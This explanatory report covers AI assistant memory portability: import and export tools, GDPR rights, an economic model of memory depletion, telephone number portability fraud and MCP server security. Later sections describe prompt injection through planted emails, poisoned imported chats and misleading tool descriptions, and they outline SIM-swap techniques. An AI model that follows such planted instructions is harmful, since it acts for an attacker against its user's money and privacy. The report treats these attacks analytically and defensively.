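Suppose Marta's brother Rui is moving in the other direction, from ChatGPT to Gemini. The quick method transfers a summary. Rui follows Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, copying the supplied prompt into ChatGPT and then pasting ChatGPT's answer into Gemini. This takes minutes and needs no help from OpenAI.

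To move the conversations themselves, Rui needs an export file from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* warns that the export can take up to seven days to arrive and that the download link expires after 24 hours. Gemini may take another day to process the file, so Rui could wait eight days, or longer if he misses the link and has to request another export. Project files and images don't transfer, according to Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*, so he has to upload those himself.

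Claude's import tool accepts a summary but no chat files. According to *AI memory belongs on your device*, a post by PebbleFlow, which sells a competing product, Anthropic launched the tool in early March 2026, about three weeks before Google's, and labelled it experimental. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) calls the move simple for people who know where to look. Marta could use the same tool to leave Gemini by asking Gemini for the summary. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that Meta's assistant accepts chat files.

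| Move | Format | Limits and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chats out of ChatGPT | ZIP file | Takes up to 7 days; link lasts 24 hours; Business and Enterprise users cannot export from settings |
| Chats out of Claude | File covering a period the user selects | Link goes to the account's email address |
| Chats into Gemini | ZIP files of up to 5 GB, five a day | Takes up to a day; loses images, generated files and project files |
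| Memory into Gemini | Pasted text | Loses whatever the old assistant's summary omits |
| Memory into Claude | Pasted summary | Brings no conversations |
| Chats into Meta's assistant | Chat files | Offers no easy way to choose which chats to bring |

These tools mostly serve private users. Google does not accept work, school or supervised accounts, so people whose employer supplies their assistant cannot transfer its history. The March launch also excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (Sanglaji). PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* reports that Google began bringing Gemini's memory and the import tools to British users on 29 April, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the same for Europe. Google was still advertising both methods in November in *Transfer your history from other AI apps into Gemini*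 (2026).

Rui can upload a newer ChatGPT file later, and Gemini will add the new conversations and overwrite the old ones. Each file can take up to a week to arrive, so this is far from a continuous feed. Companies also store conversations differently. The Data Transfer Initiative has written a common format for exported AI conversations, covering messages, context and metadata, and describes it in *AI & Data Portability*. For memory itself, Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), who work for the software company MacPaw, propose an open standard in *Memory Belongs to the User* because each company keeps memory in an incompatible form.

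Rui's imported conversations also come under new terms. Google uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models, unless he changes his settings or deletes the chats. Any choice he made in ChatGPT's settings does not transfer, so he has to make it again. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis compared five large AI platforms and found that most train on consumer chats by default and allow staff to read some of them, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

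### What European law covers

An EU user who finds these tools too limited can turn to Article 20 of the GDPR. It entitles people to a structured, machine-readable copy of the personal data they have "provided to a controller", the company that decides how to use it. They may pass that data to another company, and the old company must send it directly where technically feasible. The right covers only data that a company processes automatically, on the basis of the person's consent or a contract.

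The right to data portability covers only data that a person has "provided". In 2017 the EU's data-protection authorities interpreted this to include data that a service observes about a person as she uses it, such as her search history, but not what the company infers from that data. *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), a post on the blog The AI Downside, applies this distinction to chatbots and concludes that an assistant's own outputs often fall outside the right. On this reading, Marta could claim her typed statement that she is a vegetarian and a record of when she opens Gemini, but not Gemini's inference that she worries about money.

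Most memory entries are harder to classify. If Gemini stores the sentence "The user is a vegetarian", the fact came from Marta, but Gemini wrote the sentence and judged it worth keeping. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under the GDPR and donated it. Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of the entries, or 4%. ChatGPT created the rest unprompted.

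The researchers then had an AI model rate how well each entry followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Article 20 would cover 4% of this memory if it applied only to what users had asked ChatGPT to remember, and about 77% if it applied to anything that restated the user's words. Under either reading, it would probably exclude the inferences.

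People can get more through Article 15, the right of access, which covers all the personal data a company holds about them. The study's participants used it, and their conversation files showed each time ChatGPT had called its internal tool for writing memories. But Article 15 gives people a copy of their data without obliging the company to send it to a competitor. This method also would not capture what an assistant infers from old chats each time it answers, because those inferences are not stored as entries.

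Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues argue in *Data Portability Revisited* (2025) that this kind of law has a deeper fault, because it leaves the data with companies and lets people ask for it. They want people to be able to gather their data in a secure space they control, where AI applications would access it. Moure and colleagues, who also propose a memory store chosen by the user, think existing data rights would have to be "pushed to their limits" to make memory portable. A legislature could settle this more directly by naming inferences in the law, as the Californian bill does.

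### Could portability leave less worth moving?

Portability lets more services use what one assistant has learned, which weakens the lock-in that supporters of openness fear. Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, argue that this wider use can also reduce the amount of useful memory in the long run. Copying a memory takes no effort, but keeping it accurate depends on both the company that organises it and the person it describes, who must keep talking candidly and correcting mistakes. That person has less reason to do so if their risk grows each time another company uses the memory.

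In their model, the stock of useful memory, Q, changes from one period to the next as

next Q = (1 − δ)Q + Y,

where δ is the share that goes out of date and Y is the new memory that the person and the company produce between them. If nobody pays the person for the use of her memory, a simple version of Y is

Y = a(u − λn) + b·n(1 − n).

Here n is the share of potential buyers who get access, u is what good memory is worth to the person herself, and λ is the harm she expects from each use. The numbers a and b measure how much memory her effort and the company's effort produce. The first part of Y falls steadily as n rises. The second part follows the company's revenue, which grows until half of the potential buyers have access and then shrinks, because the company has to cut its price to reach the rest. Widening access therefore reduces new memory whenever

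aλ > b(1 − 2n).

Once half the buyers have access, the right-hand side is zero or less, so any expected harm is enough.

A two-year example with invented numbers illustrates this for one person. Marta's memory holds 100 useful items, and half of them go out of date each year. When only one company can use the memory, she talks freely and adds 50 items a year. For each additional company with access, she adds 15 fewer items a year. Each item is worth €1 a year to her when one company can use it and €1.30 when three can, before subtracting any harm from exposure.

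| Who can use the memory | Value in year 1 | Items she adds | Items in year 2 | Value in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | €100 | 50 | 100 | €100 |
| Three companies | €130 | 20 | 70 | €91 |
| Three companies that compensate her fully | €130 | 50 | 100 | €130 |

Over the two years she is €21 better off with three companies than with one, even without compensation. But the stock is shrinking, and in a third year she would have only 55 items, worth €71.50. Her total would then fall below what she would have had with one company, although the policy would have looked like a success after one year.

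The example depends on more companies holding Marta's memory, and switching assistants need not cause that. If she moved to a rival and Google deleted its copy, only one company would hold her memory, as before. But Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues point out that users cannot prove that a company has deleted its copy, so every switch may add another company that holds their memory.

The model describes a market in which a platform licenses people's memories to buyers. A user who sends her memory to an assistant she has chosen benefits from that use directly, so u should rise along with n, which weakens the result. The model also assumes that the harm is a single sum of money that grows with the memory's accuracy and reach, and that the person notices it. Chen and colleagues show that if she notices only part of the harm, she contributes more memory, so a large stock of memory could mean that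 people don't know who is using it.

They still want governments to mandate portability, paired with payment to the people whose memories companies use, because in their model a platform that controls people's memory has no reason to offer portability voluntarily. However, their model has only one platform, and they leave open whether competition would achieve the same result as a mandate. Google and Anthropic built import tools to win each other's customers, which suggests that competition achieves part of it.

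So far the evidence comes from simulation. In 36 versions of an artificial memory economy, the condition above correctly predicted whether wider access would raise or lower the stock about 86% of the time, though in the worst case it did no better than chance. This shows that the mathematics holds up under a different pattern of demand from the one it assumes, but the simulations did not test whether real people hold back.

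Chen and colleagues propose experiments that a platform could run. It could randomly vary how many services may use otherwise similar memories, keep any payment to users the same, and count what users contribute afterwards. It could also compare the effect of asking people for corrections with the effect of better engineering. They acknowledge that if nearly all the improvement comes from engineering, then *a* is close to zero and the depletion argument fails.

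The figures from ChatGPT could support either side. People asked for only 4% of their memories, so they do little to maintain them deliberately, but 77% of entries restated what they had said, so they supply most of the content. A good experiment would therefore have to measure how candidly people talk as well as how often they edit their memories. Google's staggered launch can't serve as that experiment, even though American users got the import tools weeks before British ones. British users got Gemini's memory in the same rollout as the import tools, so a comparison could not separate the effects of the two features.

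### A readable archive of private life

Portability requires someone to make a copy of the assistant's memory. Rui's ZIP file contains everything he has told ChatGPT, in readable form, and it will probably stay in his downloads folder after he has forgotten about it.

Even the much shorter list of stored memories is revealing. Dash and colleagues found that 35% of participants had health information in their stored memories. Just over half had data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health or religion, although OpenAI's policy is for ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the memories and agreed with human reviewers only about three-quarters of the time.

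Many people use chatbots instead of a doctor or a counsellor. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, writes that they discuss symptoms, medication and grief with chatbots without the protection those relationships carry. Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* gives the example of someone who asks how to get a restraining order. If she exports her chats on a computer she shares with her abuser, he could learn from the file that she is planning to leave. Lena Slachmuijlder, writing for Tech and Social Cohesion, worries that an archive on a phone could endanger people at checkpoints in conflict zones.

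Chat records have already leaked. In December 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025 researchers found that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by mistake, some of which contained passport numbers and medical records. Neither leak began with an export, so they show how sensitive chat records are but not how often exported files leak.

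Users also face a risk if they have no copy of their assistant's memory. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* describes a customer who disputes a decision, such as a loan refusal, while the company cites her old conversations with its assistant. Without her own record, she can't show that the company quoted her selectively. The paper therefore calls for both sides to have access to the records. An export gives her that access, which is a reason to make the exported file safer rather than abolish it.

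### A request from an impostor

A thief who gets into Rui's email may be able to obtain the archive without touching his computer. To guard against this, OpenAI requires anyone who exports from ChatGPT's settings to sign in and download the file from the same account before the link expires. It may also ask for proof of ownership through the account's email address or phone number.

People who have lost their passwords still have a legal right to their data, so OpenAI lets them request it through a separate privacy portal. These requests are harder to verify because the company has to distinguish an owner who has lost access from a thief. If it checked only the phone number, a fraudster could pass by having the owner's number transferred to themselves, which is a long-established technique. If it asked for an identity document, it would have to collect more personal data to release the data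 it already holds.

Delay gives some protection because, during the days that an export takes, Rui might open ChatGPT's settings and see that someone has requested one. Requiring faster transfers would shorten that period, and a continuous feed would remove it after the first approval. A mandate could keep most of the benefit by delaying only the first transfer to a new recipient and notifying the user on every device where she has signed in.

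The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) calls for companies to vet each other's security and to authenticate both the companies and the user. Authenticating the user is easy to neglect. A registry of approved recipients would keep Rui's archive from going to a sham company, but someone posing as Rui could still send it to his own account with a reputable assistant. Without reading the archive, he could then ask the assistant for the names of Rui's bank, doctor and children.

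### False memories and planted ones

Some of what an assistant remembers is wrong. A participant in the study by Dash and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "bands like Nirvana", and it stored that he liked Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same kind of inference could turn a question about a friend's illness into a record that the user is ill.

The study rated 9% of entries as weakly supported or unsupported, but this probably overstates the errors because the model that rated them had no access to files users uploaded. One "unsupported" entry was a user's name, which may have come from such a file. Participants with any memories had about 32 each, so at the 9% rate a typical user would carry about three doubtful entries to a new assistant.

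Moving an assistant's memories makes errors in them harder to catch. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) examines the text in Google's own demonstration of its import tool, which is described there as a "durable synthesis" of the person's stored memories. Gaertner observes that no person wrote this text, and that such a log records what a system inferred someone meant more than what he said. Rui could look for the conversation behind an odd entry in ChatGPT, but in Gemini he has only the entry without its source, unless he also imports the conversations. The error may then spread, since Dash and colleagues found signs that earlier memories shape later ones.

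An attacker could exploit the transfer of memory between assistants. Suppose a stranger sends Marta an email with hidden text telling her assistant to remember that her landlord has a new bank account number. If the assistant saves the false number, her current provider may be able to trace it to the stranger's email and refuse to act on it. But if Marta pastes a summary of her memories into a new assistant, the number appears in text that she supplied. A defence that limits an assistant to the privileges of whoever wrote the text would then treat the attacker's claim as Marta's and give it her privileges.

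Importing full conversations has a related weakness. An old chat may contain a malicious email that had no effect on the first assistant because its provider had trained it to resist that trick. Months later, when Marta asks the new assistant to find something in her history, it may read the email and follow its instructions. Dash and colleagues' 9% figure covers only ordinary mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate how often such an attack would succeed.

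A transfer format could help by attaching a date and an origin to every entry, so that a new assistant could treat "the user said this" differently from "this came from an email". These labels would not show that an entry was true. Chen and colleagues assume perfect records of origin throughout their paper and still find that a genuine memory can be useless. They therefore oppose any single trust score that combines where a memory came from, how well it works and whether the person allowed its use. For payment details and medical facts, a simpler safeguard is for the new assistant to ask the user to confirm each one before first relying on it.

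### Protections that stay behind

Google's tools move preferences, remembered facts, general context and chats, but the list does not include settings that protect the user. An assistant may apply stricter rules because a parent has set limits or because its provider has estimated that the user is under 18. It may also respond more carefully after a conversation about suicide. These protections are not preferences or remembered facts in the ordinary sense, so a summary is unlikely to mention them.

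Google limits the problem by blocking imports for users under 18 and for supervised accounts. This protects a 15-year-old who gives her real age. But if she opens a new personal account and claims to be an adult, she can import two years of conversations without her parents' limits. Protections that users write themselves are easier to keep. Someone recovering from an eating disorder who has told her assistant never to discuss calories can paste that instruction into Gemini, though she has to remember to do it.

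One remedy is to make such flags portable, but a crisis flag is a kind of health record, and it may be wrong. Someone who once asked about suicide while writing a novel might not want the label to follow her to every assistant she tries. Age is easier, because the old provider could tell the new one to apply the protections for teenagers without explaining why. For crises, it may be better for the new provider to make its own assessment. It can do so if the user imports her chats, and Google already reserves the right to use imported chats to protect its users. If she brings only a summary, the new provider has much less evidence.

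### Choosing what to take

Users could avoid some of these dangers by leaving sensitive material behind, but the import tools make that difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, built a free program called Selective Memory to show how users might do this. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the program reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and flags potentially sensitive conversations on subjects such as health, finances and location. The user then decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, and the program produces an edited file for the new service.

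The flags come from keyword and pattern rules, which anyone can inspect and which work without sending the archive to another AI model for sorting. But a rule that looks for words like "diagnosis" would miss "I haven't been myself since Tuesday's appointment" and would probably flag a school essay on the history of medicine. The categories also reflect particular assumptions about danger. Slachmuijlder notes that in Goma or Aleppo a person's ethnicity, religion or protest activity may matter more than her finances. Because the program is open source, local groups could add their own rules.

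The program is hard to use. Users have to install Python, a programming language, and review conversations one by one. If Rui had 1,500 conversations and the program flagged 300 of them, spending 30 seconds on each of those would take him two and a half hours. Most people would give up and move everything or nothing. Marta could not use the program at all, because it does not read Gemini's files.

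Selective Memory also begins with a full export, so the complete archive is on the user's computer before the program removes anything. The program filters conversations but not memories. If Rui deleted every chat about his divorce but pasted ChatGPT's summary of him into the new assistant, the summary could still reveal the divorce. CDT presents the program as a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act. Those companies are better placed to fix both faults, since they could let users select what to export before the file leaves their servers and apply the same choices to the summary. Claude's export, which lets users choose a period, is a small step in that direction.

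Dash and colleagues tried to stop sensitive details from entering memory. They trained AI models to rewrite a user's question before he sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general request for strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten questions avoided linking the detail to the user while preserving most of the meaning. The assistant has less to export, leak or get wrong, but it also has no record that the user is trying to quit. If many people adopted such a tool because they expected their memories to be transferred between assistants, it would produce the depletion that Chen and colleagues predict.

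## What telephone number portability did to prices and fraud

Number portability lets customers keep their telephone numbers when they switch companies. The old company must release a number to anyone who convinces it that the customer made the request, so telephone companies had to deal with impostors long before AI providers did. Singapore introduced portability for mobile phones in 1997, and many countries followed. Economists have since measured its effect on prices, and security researchers have tried to take over numbers to see how hard it is.

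### How a number moves

Phone companies used to route calls by the first digits of the number, so a customer who changed company usually had to change number too. With portability, the networks consult a shared database that records which company serves each number. Moving, or porting, a number means changing that record. If it is a mobile number, the new company must also link it to one of its SIM cards, the chips that identify phones to a network.

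In the United States, a customer who is moving her number gives the new company the details of her old account, and the new company asks the old one for the number, according to *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020). The old company checks the request and then releases the number.

In the Philippines, a customer who wants to keep her number when she changes mobile companies starts with the company she is leaving. That company confirms that she owes it nothing and has not moved her number in the past 60 days, then gives her a nine-digit code that is valid for 15 days (Olivo, Flores and Bañez, 2025, *Competition Impact Assessment of the Mobile Number Portability Act (RA No. 11202)*). She takes the code to the new company, which sends her application to a clearing house that transfers the number. The process must take no more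 than 48 hours, not counting the time the customer spends on her own steps.

Under the Philippine procedure, the company that already knows the customer does the check before a competitor gets involved. This also gives that company a last chance to talk her out of leaving, so the law forbids companies to impose conditions that would persuade her to delay or cancel. The American procedure is easier for the customer, but her old company has to judge a request that reaches it through a competitor.

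Early rules on how quickly companies had to transfer a number varied widely. By the start of 2006, Ireland and Australia had a target of two hours, while Portugal allowed 20 days and France 30. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later set a limit of one business day for simple transfers between landline companies, or between a landline and a mobile company. The FCC's *Local Number Portability Porting Interval and Validation Requirements; Telephone Number Portability* (2010) also standardised the data the two companies exchange.

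### What happened to prices

Economic theory does not settle whether portability lowers prices. A company can overcharge customers who find it hard to leave, but it also has a reason to offer new customers a low price, because it expects to keep them. Portability weakens both the ability to overcharge and the reason to discount.

The cleanest test of how portability affects prices comes from American toll-free (800) numbers. Until 1 May 1993, the three digits after 800 identified the phone company, so a business that left AT&T lost the number its customers knew. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* examined 219 AT&T contracts with large businesses. Some included toll-free service, while others covered only services that had always been portable and so show what would have happened to prices anyway.

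Prices fell by 7.8% in contracts that included toll-free service and did not change significantly in the others. Nearly half of the fall came after regulators had decided on portability but before it took effect, presumably because customers would not accept high prices when their lock-in was about to end. Toll-free calls made up about 31% of an average contract, so Viard estimates that the price of those calls fell by about 14%. The price of toll-free service sold separately fell by a similar amount. Prices fell most in the largest contracts, which is consistent with the biggest customers having been the most locked in.

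Portability had smaller effects for mobile phones. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, used data on 47 providers in 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2006, when the EU was requiring its members to introduce portability. They estimate that it cut prices by at least 4.15% and was worth at least €2.15 per person per quarter, or €880 million a quarter in total. This was only 15% of what consumers gained from cheaper and better mobile phones over those years.

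*Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) finds that monthly fees in the United States fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract, after mobile portability arrived in November 2003. This estimate is less secure than Viard's because the whole country changed at once, leaving no unaffected market for comparison, and mobile prices were falling worldwide anyway. The gains were also uneven. *The economic impact of wireless number portability* puts the fall at 19 cents a month for plans with the fewest minutes and $10.29 for those with the most.

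Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu also compared the networks' quality using scores from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Verizon, the best network in their data, and AT&T, the worst, cut prices by almost the same percentage, but Verizon gained 1.3 percentage points of market share and AT&T lost 4.2. People who had put up with a bad network to keep their number apparently left once they could take it with them. However, customers notice a bad connection far more easily than weak security, so this does not show that portable memory would move people to safer assistants.

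### When portability raised prices

The main contrary result comes from a larger, later dataset. In *Out of the Trap*, Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria (2022) followed mobile operators worldwide from 2000 to 2017 and compared those in countries that had introduced portability with those in countries that had not, or not yet. After portability, average revenue per customer rose by about 16% and the average operator's profit rose by $47 million a quarter.

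They attribute this to how operators sell. A customer typically starts with a cheap prepaid plan, gets used to the company and later upgrades to a more profitable contract. While she is locked in, she will upgrade with the same company, so operators compete for prepaid customers with very low prices. If she can take her number elsewhere, selling her a cheap prepaid plan no longer secures the contract. The data fit this account, since prepaid revenue per customer rose by 16% while contract revenue barely changed.

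Part of the disagreement with the other studies may come from measuring revenue per customer. If people talk more when calls get cheaper, revenue per customer can rise while the price of a minute falls. But Abolfathi and colleagues found no change in the minutes that prepaid customers used, so this cannot fully explain the disagreement. They also found that prices rose only where contract customers were concentrated in a few companies, at or above roughly the level that four or five equal competitors would produce.

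AI providers sell in much the same way, with a free version that leads to a subscription. Suppose a free user costs a provider $10, and one in ten later takes out a subscription that earns it $120. Each free user then brings in $12 on average, which more than covers the cost. If portable memory led half of the people who upgrade to do so with a competitor, a free user would bring in only $6, and the provider would have a reason to limit or drop the free version. It would also gain subscribers who had started on competitors' free versions, but it would gain them even without a free version of its own. Marta, who pays $20 a month, might get a better deal from portability at the expense of people who pay nothing.

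### Speed, fees and awareness

Differences in how well portability worked explain some of the variation in its effects. *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2010) compared 30 countries between 1999 and early 2006, measuring price as revenue per minute of calls. On average, a minute cost 20.1 US cents where customers could not keep their numbers when they switched, 21.0 cents where the target for a transfer was five days or less, and 23.6 cents where it was longer. These raw averages do not isolate the effect of portability, because richer countries had higher prices and were more likely to have it.

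Once Lyons allowed for income, the volume of calls and the general downward trend, prices fell by about 8% in the countries with the faster target. His model also lets each quarter's price depend partly on the last one, with a weight of 0.383, so an initial fall of 7.66% builds up over time to

7.66% ÷ (1 − 0.383) ≈ 12.4%.

The effect took about a year to appear. In countries with slower targets, he found no significant effect at all.

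Lyons had only official targets for transfer times, because most countries did not publish actual times. Countries that insisted on fast transfers may also have had tougher regulators in other ways, which would make speed look more important than it was. Britain's experience supports him, though. When transfers there took 25 days on average, 12% of households that switched company kept their number, as did about half of businesses. After the average fell to five days, those shares rose to 18% and 80%.

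Fees matter too, but only when they are high. Lyons cites a six-country comparison that found that fees below a fifth of the average monthly bill did not seem to deter many people, and that abolishing them brought no further gain.

Even a fast, free service may go unused. In the Philippines, transfers cost the customer nothing, yet people moved 0.05% of registered numbers in about the first three years. In a survey by Olivo and colleagues, 80% of respondents did not know about the law, and about 31% of those said they would probably have switched if they had known. Meanwhile, the phone companies were paying for a clearing house that could handle 10 million transfers a year, and more than 99% of that capacity went unused. A legislature that made every AI provider run a live interface for memory transfers could impose a similar cost for as little use.

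The evidence on speed also suggests how much a delay meant to stop impostors would hurt competition. Lyons chose five days as his dividing line because it split his countries into two groups of similar size, so his results do not show that two hours is better than five days. The six-country comparison suggests two days as a practical upper limit and reports that very short times do not necessarily increase demand. Holding back an assistant's first transfer for a day would therefore probably lose little of the benefit to competition. Rui's possible eight-day wait looks too long by either standard.

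### How thieves take over a number

Many banks and websites confirm a customer's identity by texting a code to her phone. A thief who controls her number receives those codes, and on some sites can use one to reset her password. To get the number, he pretends to be her. In a SIM swap, he persuades her phone company to link the number to a SIM card he has. In port-out fraud, he has the number moved to an account with another company. Either way, her own phone loses service. Criminals have used these methods to steal cryptocurrency and break into bank accounts.

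Only port-out fraud depends on portability. SIM swaps would exist without it, because people who lose phones or damage SIM cards need replacements. The best-known test of phone companies' identity checks, which Lee and colleagues carried out at Princeton University in 2019, covered SIM swaps, not port-outs.

The researchers opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five American carriers and used them for at least a week. Research assistants then called customer service, said the SIM card seemed faulty and asked to move the number to a new one. They could use only the customer's name and phone number, which a stranger might know. When they could not answer a security question, they said they had forgotten the answer or gave a wrong one. They succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts.

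| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | How the caller got through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Details of the last payment (8), recently dialled numbers (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (9), details of the last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Never passed a check (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | Never passed a check (3) |

An outsider can create the answers to both of the questions that let callers through. A thief can buy a refill card in a shop, credit it to the victim's account and then tell the carrier the date and amount of the "last payment". He can also trick the victim into calling a number he knows, then give that number to the carrier. Callers needed to pass only one check, even after failing several others. At the time, FCC rules barred carriers from relying on easily found personal details when a caller wanted a list of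 past calls, but some carriers accepted such details from a caller who wanted control of the number itself.

Lee and colleagues then looked at 145 websites that send codes by phone. At 17 of them, anyone who controlled the number could take over an account without the password. The researchers reported the flaw to all 17, and nine did not fix it.

The results are less informative about how common the fraud is. Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting head of the FCC, said that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed, according to a quote on Lee and colleagues' project website, but the study found that rate on prepaid accounts at five carriers. Contract customers may have been better protected, though the researchers tested only one such account at each of three carriers. The test also could not show how many people lose their numbers to thieves or how much money they lose.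 EPIC, an American privacy group, has urged the FCC to make carriers report incidents of fraud, which would give a better idea of its scale.

### The American rules of 2023

In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules against both kinds of fraud, citing the Princeton study more than 50 times. The rules require carriers to verify customers by secure methods before moving their numbers to a new device or provider, and to tell them immediately when anyone requests such a move (FCC 2023). According to the National Law Review, carriers must also train staff to recognise the fraud, give victims an easy way to report it, investigate promptly and give victims documents about what happened.

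The rules formally took effect on 8 January 2024, but the FCC delayed many of the main provisions indefinitely because they involve collecting information, which the White House's budget office has to approve. The remaining provisions had a deadline of 8 July 2024. In June 2024 the industry asked for more time on everything, and American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap Port-Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024) reports that the FCC granted part of the request. The FCC later asked the budget office to approve the porting provisions. It is unclear whether every provision is in force as of late 2026.

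American customers have been able to keep their mobile numbers when switching carriers since 2003, and by 2010 the FCC was shortening some transfers to one business day. It did not adopt rules to stop impostors from transferring customers' numbers until 2023. California's bill on AI assistants risks repeating this sequence, since it sets precise requirements for speed but asks only for "reasonable" security. Carriers presumably thought it was reasonable to verify customers by asking about recently dialled numbers, until testing showed that impostors could pass the check.

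### From a number to a memory

An AI provider could easily make the carriers' mistakes. If it let a user who had lost his password prove his identity by describing a recent conversation, it would be relying on the same sort of evidence as a carrier that asks about the last payment or the last call. Anyone who had seen the user's screen, or had sent him an article that he then discussed with ChatGPT, could answer.

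The theft of an assistant's memory would be harder to detect and undo than the theft of a phone number, because a number can be in only one place. When a thief takes a customer's number, her phone goes dead, so she may notice within hours, and her phone company can give the number back. If he obtained a copy of her assistant's memory, her assistant would go on working as before. She might never find out, and nobody could make him forget what he had read. Notice before a transfer is therefore more important for memory than for numbers, and a quick way to reverse the transfer is much less useful.

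Carriers' weak checks became dangerous partly because banks and websites had begun to treat control of a phone number as proof of identity. Weak checks might have been tolerable if they protected only a phone bill. Similarly, if shops and banks came to accept an assistant's confirmation that its user had approved a payment, an impostor who took over the user's assistant account could spend her money as well as read her history.

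The price studies apply to assistants only loosely. A phone number is a short string of digits in a format that every company accepts, and it transfers completely or not at all. An assistant's memory has no agreed format, and today's tools move only part of it. Even for phones, much of the cost of switching remained after portability. Lyons cites a study of South Korea in which portability cut the average switching cost by more than 35%, while prices kept falling at about the same rate as before. The reduction would probably be smaller for assistants, unless a mandate achieved a much fuller transfer than existing tools do.

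Number portability is also no guide to what happens after the transfer. An imported memory can contain planted instructions that the new assistant may follow, whereas the new phone company connects calls to a number without interpreting it.

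## How secure are the integrations assistants use today?

Once Marta's new assistant has her history, she will want it to read her mail, check her calendar and buy from the shops she uses. Many such integrations run over MCP, the standard servers use to offer tools to assistants. Thousands of developers have published MCP servers without any law requiring them to, so researchers can measure how safe integrations are in an open system with almost no vetting.

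### How an integration can harm its user

A server can be insecure even if its developer means no harm. Suppose a hobbyist writes one that places orders with Marta's supermarket but forgets to make it check who is sending requests. If it stores her login, any stranger who can reach it over a network can place orders at her expense.

A tool's description can mislead the assistant. The assistant reads the server developer's description before using a tool, and a language model can't reliably tell a description from an instruction. The description of a tool for adding up bills might also include an instruction to pass on a private file. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The user would probably never see the instruction, because assistants typically don't show the full description when they use a tool.

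A server that was safe when Marta approved it may become unsafe later. Its developer could sell it, lose control of it to an attacker, or have planned the change from the start. Her assistant would still trust the server because its name had not changed.

Users are open to prompt injection even when the servers their assistants connect to are sound, because a mail server that works as intended still passes on whatever strangers send. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) points out that an attacker doesn't need to interact with the assistant directly, since he can leave instructions in a document that the user later asks it to summarise.

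The Android order requires an assistant to have a certificate before it can use the restricted features, but the conditions made public so far concern the assistant and its developer. These conditions could reduce the danger from hostile text and misleading descriptions, but they would not address the hobbyist's supermarket server.

### How common are weak servers?

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted every entry in the official public registry of MCP servers in August 2026 and found 21,643. Kraishan then scanned the 14,353 servers with available source code for 31 patterns typical of unsafe software. The scanner flagged a high-severity weakness in 11.14% of these.

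Scanners of this kind raise many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 alarms by hand and judged 56% of them genuine. The share was 93% for software components whose version the developer had not fixed, but only 17% for code that seemed to let an outsider run commands. Kraishan therefore scaled down each type of weakness by the scanner's accuracy for that type. Three high-severity types remained: servers open to anyone who can reach them (6.83%), servers that pass a user's credentials on to another service (0.54%), and servers that could let an outsider run commands (0.18%). Few servers had more than one weakness, so the shares can simply be added:

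6.83% + 0.54% + 0.18% = 7.55%,

or roughly 7.6% of the servers scanned.

If Marta connected ten servers drawn at random, the chance that at least one had such a weakness would be

1 − (1 − 0.076)¹⁰ ≈ 55%.

She would not choose servers at random. She would probably use a large company's server for her calendar, and she might prefer servers that many people had starred on the code-sharing site GitHub. The scanner flagged 7.5% of the most-starred tenth of servers. If the same proportion of those alarms were false, she would still have about a 41% chance of at least one weakness among ten such servers. Kraishan found no steady relationship between popularity and safety below that top tenth.

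A weakness leads to an attack only if someone finds it, can reach it and wants what it exposes. If attackers exploited 1% of weak servers each year, an invented figure, Marta's chance of being attacked through one of her ten servers would be about 0.8% a year. The census can't supply the real rate because Kraishan read the servers' code without running any of them. It also leaves out other marketplaces and the third of the registry that had no code to read, and one person judged all the alarms.

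In July 2026, Padilla (*Exposed by Design*, 2026) found 640 servers running on the internet, tested 414 of them and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' developers. One server passed search requests to its database without checking them, and its developer has since fixed the flaw.

Of the 414 servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to another without handing over a password. This overstates how many servers were unprotected, because some of them require other credentials, such as a fixed key. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. Selection also inflates the 91.8%, since Padilla did not test servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, so the best-protected servers were the most likely to be left out.

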